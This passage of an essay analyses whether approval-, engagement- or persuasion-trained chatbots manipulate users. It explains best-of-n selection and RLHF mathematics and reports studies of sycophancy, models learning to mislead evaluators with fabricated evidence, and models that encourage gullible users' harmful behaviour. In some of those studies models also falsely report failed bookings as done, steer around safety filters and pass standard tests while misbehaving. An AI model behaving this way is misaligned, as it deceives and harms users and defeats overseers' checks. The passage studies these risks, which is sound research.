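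Ranking drafts solely by whether the user would agree raised the predicted chance of the user's return by 1.47 percentage points over choosing a draft at random. Ranking them by a mixture of 26 behaviours raised it by about the same amount, 1.54 points. But the share of user messages expressing agreement rose by 8.6 points under the agreement ranking and by only 1.25 under the mixture. Under the agreement ranking, users also wrote shorter messages and reported fewer insights. Zhu and colleagues describe the agreement result as sycophancy. Both rankings chose among four drafts, so by the formula they moved a single reply equally far from the unfiltered model, and the difference in the conversations came from what each ranking selected for.

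The users in that comparison were simulated and their return was predicted, so Zhu and colleagues rely on the order of the results, not their size. They also chose not to use best-of-n selection in the live product, because it multiplies the compute needed for each reply and the system cannot show or speak a word until it has finished and scored every draft. Instead, they trained the model to favor high-scoring replies. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta also selects replies in training for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, using rejection sampling on real users' prompts.

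Choosing the option with the largest predicted effect also tends to select options whose effect was overestimated. *SAGE* (2026) reports an example from the same mental-health chatbot, though the choice there was among the chatbot's standing instructions, not single replies. In each of eight rounds, the developers tried several sets of instructions on live users for about 48 hours and kept the set after which the most users returned the next day. The winners' measured gains combined to an increase of 29.4%, but the company's separate usage statistics showed 13.7% over the same period. The paper attributes the inflation of the larger figure to the "winner's curse", because the option that wins such a comparison has often measured well by chance.

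For the same reason, the highest of twelve persuasion scores is probably too high, and a draft can win because the scoring program overrated it. The system then sends the homeowner a message chosen for an effect that the message does not have. If the scoring program is unreliable, generating more drafts makes this worse, because there are more chances for it to overrate one. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study a procedure that picks a draft at random, with higher-scoring drafts more likely to be picked. They find that this reduces the damage from overrating, especially when the scoring program is poor.

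The softer procedure has a setting that ranges from always sending the top-scoring draft to ignoring the scores, which is equivalent to sending a single unselected draft. An account on which a message either is or isn't manipulative would need a cutoff somewhere in this range, and the procedure has no obvious place for one.

### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Selecting messages for persuasiveness does not always leave people worse informed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about short science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. In a debate, two models that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, the comparison format, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong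 half the time, and the judge could ask it questions. In both formats, models could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text.

Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive mainly through best-of-n selection. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. GPT-4-Turbo, like the judge, could not see the story, so it had no direct way to favour the true answer.

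With sixteen drafts per argument, AI judges answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate and 54% after a consultation, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For human judges the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. As the models became more persuasive, the judges' accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultations. Selection helped the model defending the true answer more than its opponent in debates, but in consultations it helped models defending false answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this, that models trained with RLHF already argue well for true answers, which leaves selection more room to improve the case for false ones, including by deception.

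The trends come from AI judges. The human trial compared the two formats using models that selected from sixteen drafts, so it shows that people judged better after debates, but not that more selection would have improved their judgement.

When the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, accuracy fell in both formats, because models defending a false answer could lie more easily. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy rose. The more persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations. The researchers had told the judges to trust only quotations the program had verified, so one way to write a winning argument was to find real evidence. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a check, a debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. They also caution that their debaters had better information than the judges but not greater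 reasoning ability, and that training had already inclined the models towards honesty.

So selection for persuasion need not mislead an audience, at least when an opponent can reply and the audience can check the evidence. Some of the selected arguments may still have been harmful, since half of them supported the wrong answer and the system had picked those for their persuasiveness too. The judges did better because the arguments for the right answer improved more.

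This makes the experiment awkward for an account that considers only where messages come from. The debaters' and consultants' arguments were selected in the same way, but more selection helped the judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy. A debater who wins with accurate quotations chosen only because they win is in the same position as Gorin's politician, so Klenk's view and that of Pepp and her co-authors would again lead to different verdicts.

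The homeowner's situation is more like a consultation than a debate, since only one adviser speaks and no program marks the figures as verified. But the drop in accuracy among judges of consultations does not directly apply here. The researchers fixed each consultant's conclusion in advance, so selection could only strengthen the case for it, whereas the twelve-draft system can also choose between conclusions. If seven drafts recommend refinancing and five recommend waiting, the outcome depends on whether good mortgage advice tends to score higher than bad advice. Showing the homeowner the highest-scoring draft on each side would be closer to a debate, although the system would still have chosen both drafts for their persuasiveness.

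## How training on approval, engagement or persuasion changes a model

Although training leaves no log of rejected drafts, anyone who has the model from before and after training can calculate how much more or less likely training made a particular reply. To interpret that number, we need to know what the developer rewarded and how rewards change a model's probabilities.

### From ratings to weights

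*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of the method to language models. People picked the best of four replies, and a reward model learned from their choices. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used a similar method to turn GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

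OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This produced the reference model for the later stages. Next, OpenAI's models wrote four to nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked each set. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model learned from these comparisons to give every reply a score. The predicted chance that a rater will prefer one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. A reply that leads by d points has a 1/(1 + exp(−d)) chance of being preferred, which is 50% for equal scores, 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a score describes the tendency of a group whose members often disagreed.

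In the last stage, the model received one of about 31,000 prompts, wrote a single reply and got a score from the reward model. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the weights to favour high-scoring replies. Nobody rated these replies, so the training selected for the approval that the reward model predicted from people's reactions to other replies.

A model trained on scores alone can drift towards strange replies that the reward model overrates. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, trace this problem, called over-optimisation, to a shortage of data. The reward model's scores are unreliable for replies unlike those it was trained on, and training then reinforces replies that it scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before this training.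 The penalty for a reply is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, so a large β keeps the two models close.

### How far training favoured one reply

In approval training, the objective is to maximise the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If training could set the probability of every reply freely, the best policy would have a simple form.

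Call a reply's score minus its penalty its net score. At the optimum, all replies to a prompt have the same net score, because otherwise moving a little probability from a reply with a low net score to one with a high net score would improve the total. So for some constant c, the reward minus β·log(new probability/old probability) equals c for every reply. Rearranging this, and choosing c so that the new probabilities add up to one, gives the formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

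new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward/β) over all possible replies to the prompt. It is the same for every reply to that prompt, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Dividing both sides by the old probability and taking logarithms gives the log-probability ratio of a single reply:

log-probability ratio = reward/β − log Z

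This number measures how far training favoured the reply. It is positive only if the reward is greater than β·log Z, the constant c from the derivation.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to the homeowner's question, and β is 1. Then Z is about 3.14 and the break-even score is 1.14.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Probability after | Log-probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
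| Clear advice | 50% | 1 | 43% | −0.14 |
| Clear advice with a compliment | 20% | 2 | 47% | +0.86 |
| Vague advice | 30% | 0 | 10% | −1.14 |

The average score before training is 0.9. Plain, clear advice scores slightly higher but becomes less likely, because it loses more probability to the complimentary version than it gains from the vague one. Whenever replies differ in score, the break-even score is higher than the reference model's average, so a reply with an average score always becomes less likely. In this example, 53% of the answers users receive after training are ones that training made less likely.

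A smaller β gives the same scores more weight. With β at 0.5, the probability of the complimentary answer would rise to 73%. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 in most of its PPO runs. At that value, the formula would give the other two answers a combined probability of less than one in a hundred million. Reward models differ in the range of their scores, so the same β can restrict training heavily in one project and only slightly in another. Trained chatbots still vary their answers, which suggests that training usually stops well short of the optimum.

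Real training also only approximates the formula for a deeper reason. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that the derivation treats the policy as an arbitrary function, as if training could adjust the answers to each prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding a reply to one question changes the replies to others. Ratings can therefore affect the homeowner's paragraph even if no rater saw a question about refinancing. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were rare in its training data.

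The formula therefore cannot predict how training changed the probability of the refinancing paragraph, but an investigator with the model's weights from before and after training can measure the change. The investigator calculates the paragraph's probability under each model, token by token, and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which doesn't require knowing β or Z. The result includes all of training's effects on the paragraph's probability, including side effects that were not rewarded.

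For two replies to the same prompt, log Z cancels out, and at the optimum the difference between their log-probability ratios equals the difference between their rewards divided by β. In the example, the compliment accounts for a difference of 0.86 − (−0.14) = 1. An investigator could compare the refinancing paragraph with a version that adds the warning about paying interest for longer. If training had raised the probability of the version without the warning more, that would be evidence that training favoured leaving it out.

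Rafailov and colleagues use the same relationship to train a language model without a reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the weights to make the replies people preferred more probable relative to the ones they rejected. Each reply's score is β times the log-probability ratio. A developer who uses DPO has no reward model to inspect, but has still trained on people's approval.

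Some researchers replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance, partly to reduce over-optimisation. Wu and colleagues give a general formula for the optimum under many such penalties. Under all of these penalties, a higher reward still means a larger increase in probability, but the log-probability ratio no longer equals the reward divided by β, minus a constant. Wu and colleagues also report that most practical systems still use the KL penalty.

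### What each signal selects for

The mathematics of training is the same whatever the reward measures. But for a causal-history account of manipulation, it matters whose reaction the developer recorded and whether that reaction is the influence someone later complains about.

**Approval from paid raters.** The contractors who trained InstructGPT wrote some of the prompts themselves, but they mainly judged answers to questions from OpenAI's customers. They had passed a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness. They also saw several replies side by side. A contractor who read one refinancing answer with the warning about interest and another without it could notice the omission, but the homeowner sees only one answer.

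Training a chatbot for approval gives much stronger support to a complaint about flattery than to a complaint that it talked the homeowner into refinancing. A rater can approve of an answer that leaves the decision open, and can mark down a convincing answer for being rude.

**Reactions from users.** In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama models partly on users' heart reactions to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. These users were reacting to answers to their own questions, so they were closer to the homeowner's position than a contractor was. But only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left one as they said goodbye, so few can have come from people deciding about a mortgage.

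The reward model learned to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal, and Han and colleagues say that, used alone, it would mostly reward a positive tone. A heart shows that somebody liked a reply enough to press a button. Training on hearts therefore strongly supports a complaint about flattery, but it supports a complaint about bad financial advice only if people liked the advice itself.

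**Time spent and return visits.** Engagement is difficult to turn into a reward for a single reply because it depends on a whole conversation or several of them. Irvine and colleagues' engagement filter counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. The final replies of every conversation therefore counted as failures, even if the user left because the last answer was satisfactory. They described training the weights on these scores as a later step.

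Engagement can also influence which model people use without serving as a training reward. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) measures the average time each visitor spends with a chatbot and uses it to compare whole systems in A/B tests. OpenAI describes something similar for ChatGPT, where a small number of users try a candidate model before release and the company looks at their ratings and usage patterns. At this stage, developers accept or reject a finished model with all its habits.

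Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, and they chose hearts partly as a substitute. Meta AI users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and a heart from someone who never came back would have earned the same reward. Under the condition Pepp and her co-authors propose, training on hearts can therefore explain a warm tone, but it does not directly explain users' habit of returning, even if the company wanted both.

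*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a system rewarded over a longer period has more opportunities to manipulate, because it can influence somebody gradually. InstructGPT's training scored one reply at a time, so a reply could earn nothing extra for making the user more likely to return the next week. When somebody complains that a chatbot made them dependent on it, a reward for return visits is a better explanation than a reward for single replies.

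**Measured change of belief** is the training signal closest to the complaint that a chatbot talked somebody into something. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on actual shifts in opinion among British crowd-workers discussing politics. It is an open question how well those reactions predict a homeowner's response to financial advice. They also tried to put this selection into the model's weights by training it to imitate persuasive conversations. The formula above does not describe that training, because imitation involves no penalised reward.

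Other researchers have used belief change as a reward in reinforcement learning, but with a model as the audience instead of a person. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model learned to persuade a larger one. It also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained with, so it had learned more than the quirks of one listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards each turn of a conversation by how much it changes a simulated listener's belief state. These methods count as selection for an effect on people only if the simulated listeners resemble people, and success with other language models does not establish that resemblance.

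A reward for belief change also does not depend on whether the model changed the belief in a good or bad way. A clear explanation of fees and a false claim that rates will rise tomorrow earn the same reward if they shift opinion equally. Klenk's account centres on this indifference to reasons.

### What else shapes a current model

Developers train modern chatbots only partly on people's reactions. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that it first trains a model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness, users' approval and other things.

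Some of these rewards need not depend on anyone's reaction. When a program checks a long division or runs code against tests, a correct answer earns the reward whether or not anyone enjoys reading it. If a developer trained a model only on such tasks, selection would still shape the model, but not selection for an effect on an audience.

Rewards based on written principles are harder to classify. Rafailov and colleagues describe a method in which a language model replaces human raters and compares replies using a written rubric, for example on harmlessness. But that model may itself have learned from people's approval, in which case its preferences could pass on what those people liked. The classification also depends on the rubric. A machine can apply either "prefer the answer whose figures are correct", which selects for accuracy, or "prefer the answer that a customer would find more reassuring",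 which selects for a predicted effect.

A company can also combine written principles and user reactions in training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, explains that the company starts from written principles and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models how to apply them. A reply may therefore follow a written rule in the way users happened to like.

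It would help to know what proportion of a model's training selects for effects on people, but nobody could calculate this for GPT-4o from OpenAI's account. OpenAI says there that the relative weights of its reward signals shape the resulting behaviour, but it does not give the weights or say which judgements come from people, programs or other models. The mixture may also differ in the models OpenAI has released since.

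Han and colleagues do report their reward weights. All three of their test models had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. At 0.1, hearts made up 9% of the total weight. But the helpfulness reward also reflected approval, because it came from a model that had learned which of two replies annotators preferred. Hearts and helpfulness together made up 73% of the weight. The safety reward also came from people's judgements, and including it brings the share to 100%.

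The right figure depends on whether a trained annotator's judgement counts as an effect on an audience. An essay that earns a high mark has affected the examiner, but if the mark simply reflects the essay's quality, we wouldn't normally say that its author selected it for that effect. The same applies to an annotator who follows written guidelines to penalise a dangerous answer. A user tapping a heart because a reply felt kind is much closer to the effects that causal-history accounts describe. Either way, the weights are a poor measure of how much each reward influenced the model, because Han and colleagues applied the three rewards to different sets of prompts, and a reward with a small weight can still change behaviour a lot if its scores vary widely. With the weight on hearts at 0.3, the rate of heart reactions rose by 28% in a live test.

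### Does every reply trace back to ratings?

The puzzle depends on the assumption that training on people's ratings helps cause every reply a rating-trained model writes. This is plainly true in one sense, because the ratings helped set the weights the model uses to write everything. But mathematically, the ratings can be related to a particular reply in very different ways.

Training can make a reply less likely. In the three-answer example, approval training reduced the share of plain, clear advice to 43% and increased the share of the complimentary version. It would be strange to say that a homeowner received the plain answer because of its power to please, when a model without that training would have given it more often.

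A reply may also have been so likely under the reference model that training could barely make it more likely. If the reference model already names Paris in 98% of its answers about the capital of France, training can make that answer at most about 1.02 times as likely. Ratings might still have changed other parts of the same message, for example by adding a cheerful offer of further help.

Ratings can leave the probabilities of a model's replies unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt does not change the optimal policy. If raters like all the plausible answers to a long division equally well, their ratings make none of those answers more likely than the others, and only a separate reward for correctness determines which ones training favours. This result concerns the idealised optimum. In a real model, training on other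 prompts could still affect the answers to the division, because all prompts share the same weights.

Training can also strongly favour replies for their accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They had told their contractors to consider truthfulness, so a faithful summary may be probable largely because people checking for faithfulness approved of it. Such a summary resembles the physics teacher's explanation more than a sales pitch. Its log-probability ratio might still be as high as a flattering reply's, because the ratio measures how far training favoured a reply but not what the raters liked about it.

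A ratio near zero is also ambiguous, because the reference model is itself a product of selection. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their reference model by how well its replies scored with the reward model, before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI trains new models partly on responses from existing ones, which may already have gone through approval training. A flattering habit copied this way would be in both the reference model and the finished model, so comparing them would show almost no change.

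*Characterizing Manipulation* notes that models can also learn manipulative behaviour from their original training text, by imitating what people have written. The internet contains many advertisements and fundraising appeals that survived because they worked on readers, and a model can learn their techniques without anybody rating its replies. If a causal-history account counts that kind of selection too, even a model with no approval training has some selection for effect in its past.

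## What training on approval and persuasion has been found to leave in messages

Researchers can test how approval training changes a model's messages by giving the model the same prompts before and after the training. If the training leaves a tendency in every reply, we have some reason to judge all replies alike. But we can infer much less about any one reply from the fact that a developer trained the model on approval if the tendency appears only with certain questions or users.

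### Saying yes whatever the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a general tendency. It uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense of talk without regard for truth. In its simulated shop, a customer who could see only prices asked an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as a phone that supports 5G. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and compared Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

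| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A "yes" from the trained assistant gives the customer much weaker evidence that the product has the feature. Before training, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to say yes when the product had the feature as when it lacked it, but after training it was only 1.4 times as likely.

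The model had not become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. Their index of indifference is one minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is 0 when claims always match beliefs or, as with a consistent liar, always contradict them, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

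This indifference matters even when the assistant tells the truth. Suppose the phone does support 5G and the assistant says so. The untrained model would very probably have said the same. But the trained model would also have said it about two times in three if the phone had lacked 5G. Klenk's older test is whether a speaker would have used the same means even if those means had not revealed the person's reasons, and the trained model usually would have. The true reply is harder to fault on Pepp and her co-authors' account, because it gives the customer the fact they asked for.

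Bullshit increased much less when the model was not playing a shop assistant. In the shop assistant's replies, paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%, and unverified claims rose by 55.6%. The four forms of bullshit that the researchers counted rose by roughly 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios in which the model played 100 other kinds of assistant, and by 4% to 10% on political prompts. The counts came from a language model that matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. Individual judges agreed poorly with one another about what counts as bullshit, so the smaller increases deserve some caution.

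### Wrong answers that look right

The shop's customers could not check a claim before they rated it. In an earlier experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people could check but had little time. Thirty-five evaluators judged answers to questions about long passages, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged computer programs, with ten minutes per program and the chance to run their own tests.

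The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected for their work on debate. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

Training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points, but the model gave hardly any more correct answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With the other reward, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

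For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. Approval rose by 14.3 points and acceptance of wrong programs by 18.3 points. An automated reward can therefore have the same result as human ratings if it is given to any work a hurried person would approve.

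Nobody had rewarded either model for misleading people, but the researchers concluded from the evaluators' comments that the question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and failed mainly on cases people did not think to test.

A model may learn to write well-organised arguments because raters find them convincing. These arguments can mislead readers when the answer is wrong, but they help readers accept something true when it is correct. Fabricated evidence, however, is a fault whichever answer it supports. The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors.

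### Sales pitches, campaign statements and posts

A shop or political campaign would reward a model for winning people over, which is closer to persuasion than to approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, said what they thought of the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. In the version reported below, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought.

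El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the results.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaigns: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaigns: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
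| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the largest of these changes as a 188.6% increase in disinformation. That is correct, but the share of posts in which GPT-4o found disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, although its posts became more popular with the simulated audience. The rate rose in the other nine combinations of model and problem.

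Some of the increases are also hard to attribute to selection for effect. When El and Zou trained Qwen only to imitate winning pitches, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about nine to about fifteen misleading pitches for the 1,024 products in the test set. But the trained model beat the original only 0.08 percentage points more often than chance. If the training hardly made the pitches more persuasive, it is not obvious that persuasiveness explains the six extra misleading pitches.

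Training probably also changed many pitches that did not misrepresent the product. El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's pitches from before and after training to people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. Misrepresentation cannot explain most of that lead. If the pitches in the trial were typical, GPT-4o would have detected misrepresentation in about 2.6% of the trained ones. Even if people had preferred every one of those and split evenly on the rest, the trained model would have won only 51.3% of the comparisons. Training must also have made many ordinary pitches more appealing, perhaps by making them clearer or more gushing.

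### Two per cent of users

A model that knows something about its users can behave differently with each of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely.

In each round of training, the model talked to thousands of users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 on their behalf. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They then adjusted the weights to make replies like the first group more likely and those like the second less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model. Their algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), only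 needs each reply to be labeled good or bad. This suits the feedback companies get from users, who seldom compare two answers to the same question.

At first, the researchers made every user "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win the user's positive feedback. They tried four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them. It told one simulated pharmacist that her plan to sell medicine from her workplace to pay for gambling was clever.
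- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket or a table with a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
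- **Politics.** The model already tended to agree with users' opinions, and it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

These behaviours emerged within a few rounds. Similar ones emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

Not everyone who asks for help with an addiction wants encouragement to continue, so in the therapy setting Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning receptive to such encouragement. The model could read notes on each user's job, history and character, which suggested that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while replying appropriately to the vast majority of the others. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would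 disappear with a smaller minority.

The model also learned to target gameable users when their notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the original model careful with them, which would have slowed training.

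Standard tests missed most of this. On two existing sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language, even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users had been gameable, there was no difference. General tests do not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so a model can pass them and still encourage a vulnerable user to steal. The behaviours did carry over from the training situations to other topics within the same setting, and often to other settings.

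#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing ordinary safety training into every round did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model was safer.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini read the highly rated conversations and remove the harmful ones before the model learned from them. Filtering often helped, but none of the several versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

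The filter recognised most harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings, but the model still learned to behave harmfully there from borderline conversations that the filter had judged acceptable. So a developer could check every example the model learned from, find nothing clearly wrong with any of them, and still end up with a harmful model.

Williams and colleagues ran their experiments without real users, and they say that parts of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that fails every time. The experiments show that targeting can emerge from this kind of training, but they don't measure how often it does in commercial products.

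### A message to one of the other 98%

A user whose notes describe him as independent might ask the therapy chatbot about his gambling and get sound advice. The original model would probably have given him similar advice, and users like him rewarded such advice during training. Training may therefore have made the advice slightly more likely or barely changed its probability. Williams and colleagues measured whether replies were harmful, not how much training changed their probabilities, so their results do not show which happened.

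If training did favour the advice, it did so because people who wanted good advice approved of it, much as the physics teacher keeps the explanation that helped earlier pupils understand. Pepp and her co-authors would have no reason to call the advice manipulative, since neither the advice nor its effect on similar users bypasses anyone's judgement.

Klenk's view is less favorable. The chatbot resembles his trickster, who turned to rational argument only after discovering that the voters were rational and well informed. If the notes had said that this man was gullible, the same model would probably have encouraged him to keep gambling. It gives each kind of user whatever that kind of user rewards, which for this man happens to be good advice. This is a serious complaint about the system but a weaker one about the advice, because a model that wasn't trained on gameable feedback would have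 given him the same advice.

The model also sorts users imperfectly. In another follow-up, half the users were gameable, but all users began with identical messages and had no notes, so the model could tell them apart only by how they behaved in the conversation. Harmful behaviour appeared in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. In that 20%, the model mistook users who would never have rewarded the behaviour for gameable ones.

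Williams and colleagues expect the number of such mistakes to depend on how common gameable users are, and simple arithmetic supports them. If a model cannot tell which users are gameable, a harmful reply raises its expected reward only when the expected gain from gameable users exceeds the expected loss from everyone else. If half of users are gameable, the gain from each need only be larger than the loss from each of the others, but if 2% are, it must be more than 49 times as large, and the model should give everyone safe replies.

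The calculation changes when a user's messages contain a clue to whether that user is gameable. Suppose that a certain anxious way of writing appears in the messages of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest. If 2% of all users are gameable, then about 65% of the people who write this way are gameable, and a model that encourages everyone who writes this way will also encourage the 35% who are not. A homeowner who is able to judge financial advice might therefore receive a reply fitted to people who reward reassurance, because a worried question about a mortgage resembles the questions those people ask.

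This kind of targeting is more likely when ratings come from users than when they come from hired raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the hired rater who will judge its reply, so training can favour only what works on raters in general. When users give the ratings, the model can learn what works on a particular sort of person.

### Why one reward pushes different replies in different directions

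Ordinary training can produce targeting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the same reward can make a model more sycophantic on one prompt and less on another. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide possible replies into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

The formula for approval training gives each reply a weight of exp(reward/β), so agreement becomes more common on a prompt exactly when the agreeing replies have a higher average weight than the correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on the reference model, and it is small where that model rarely agreed. If agreeing replies have twice the average weight of correcting ones, training raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 67%, but from 1% to only about 2%.

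The strength of the training can determine whether agreement becomes more or less common. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing replies gets 5 and the rest get 0. Agreeing replies average only 0.5, so gentle training, with a large β, makes agreement rarer. Stronger training, with β at 1, makes agreement more common, because the few agreeing replies that raters loved raise its average weight to 15.7, compared with 2.7 for correction.

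Shapira and colleagues found that, on roughly 30% to 40% of their prompts, publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to replies that agreed with the user than to replies that corrected the user. To make the prompts, they took factual questions and either added a mistaken suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. A model then wrote 64 replies of each kind for each prompt.

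The researchers then used best-of-n selection with a reward model on both groups of prompts. Choosing among more drafts made the system more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on prompts where correction had scored higher. Across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before. Sycophancy can therefore increase overall even when the reward favours correction on most prompts. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct when it wrote the scored replies, so replies written without that instruction might score somewhat differently.

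Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the people who compare replies. They cite an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that people who rate answers to their own questions will tend to reward agreement with their mistakes, whereas independent raters may know better. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks from users should produce more sycophancy than ratings from contractors.

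They also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. The change is a penalty for replies that agree with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at the reference model's level. This result remains theoretical, and it depends on a program that can reliably detect agreement. Such a program would be difficult to build because a reply can endorse a belief merely by what it leaves out.

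### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

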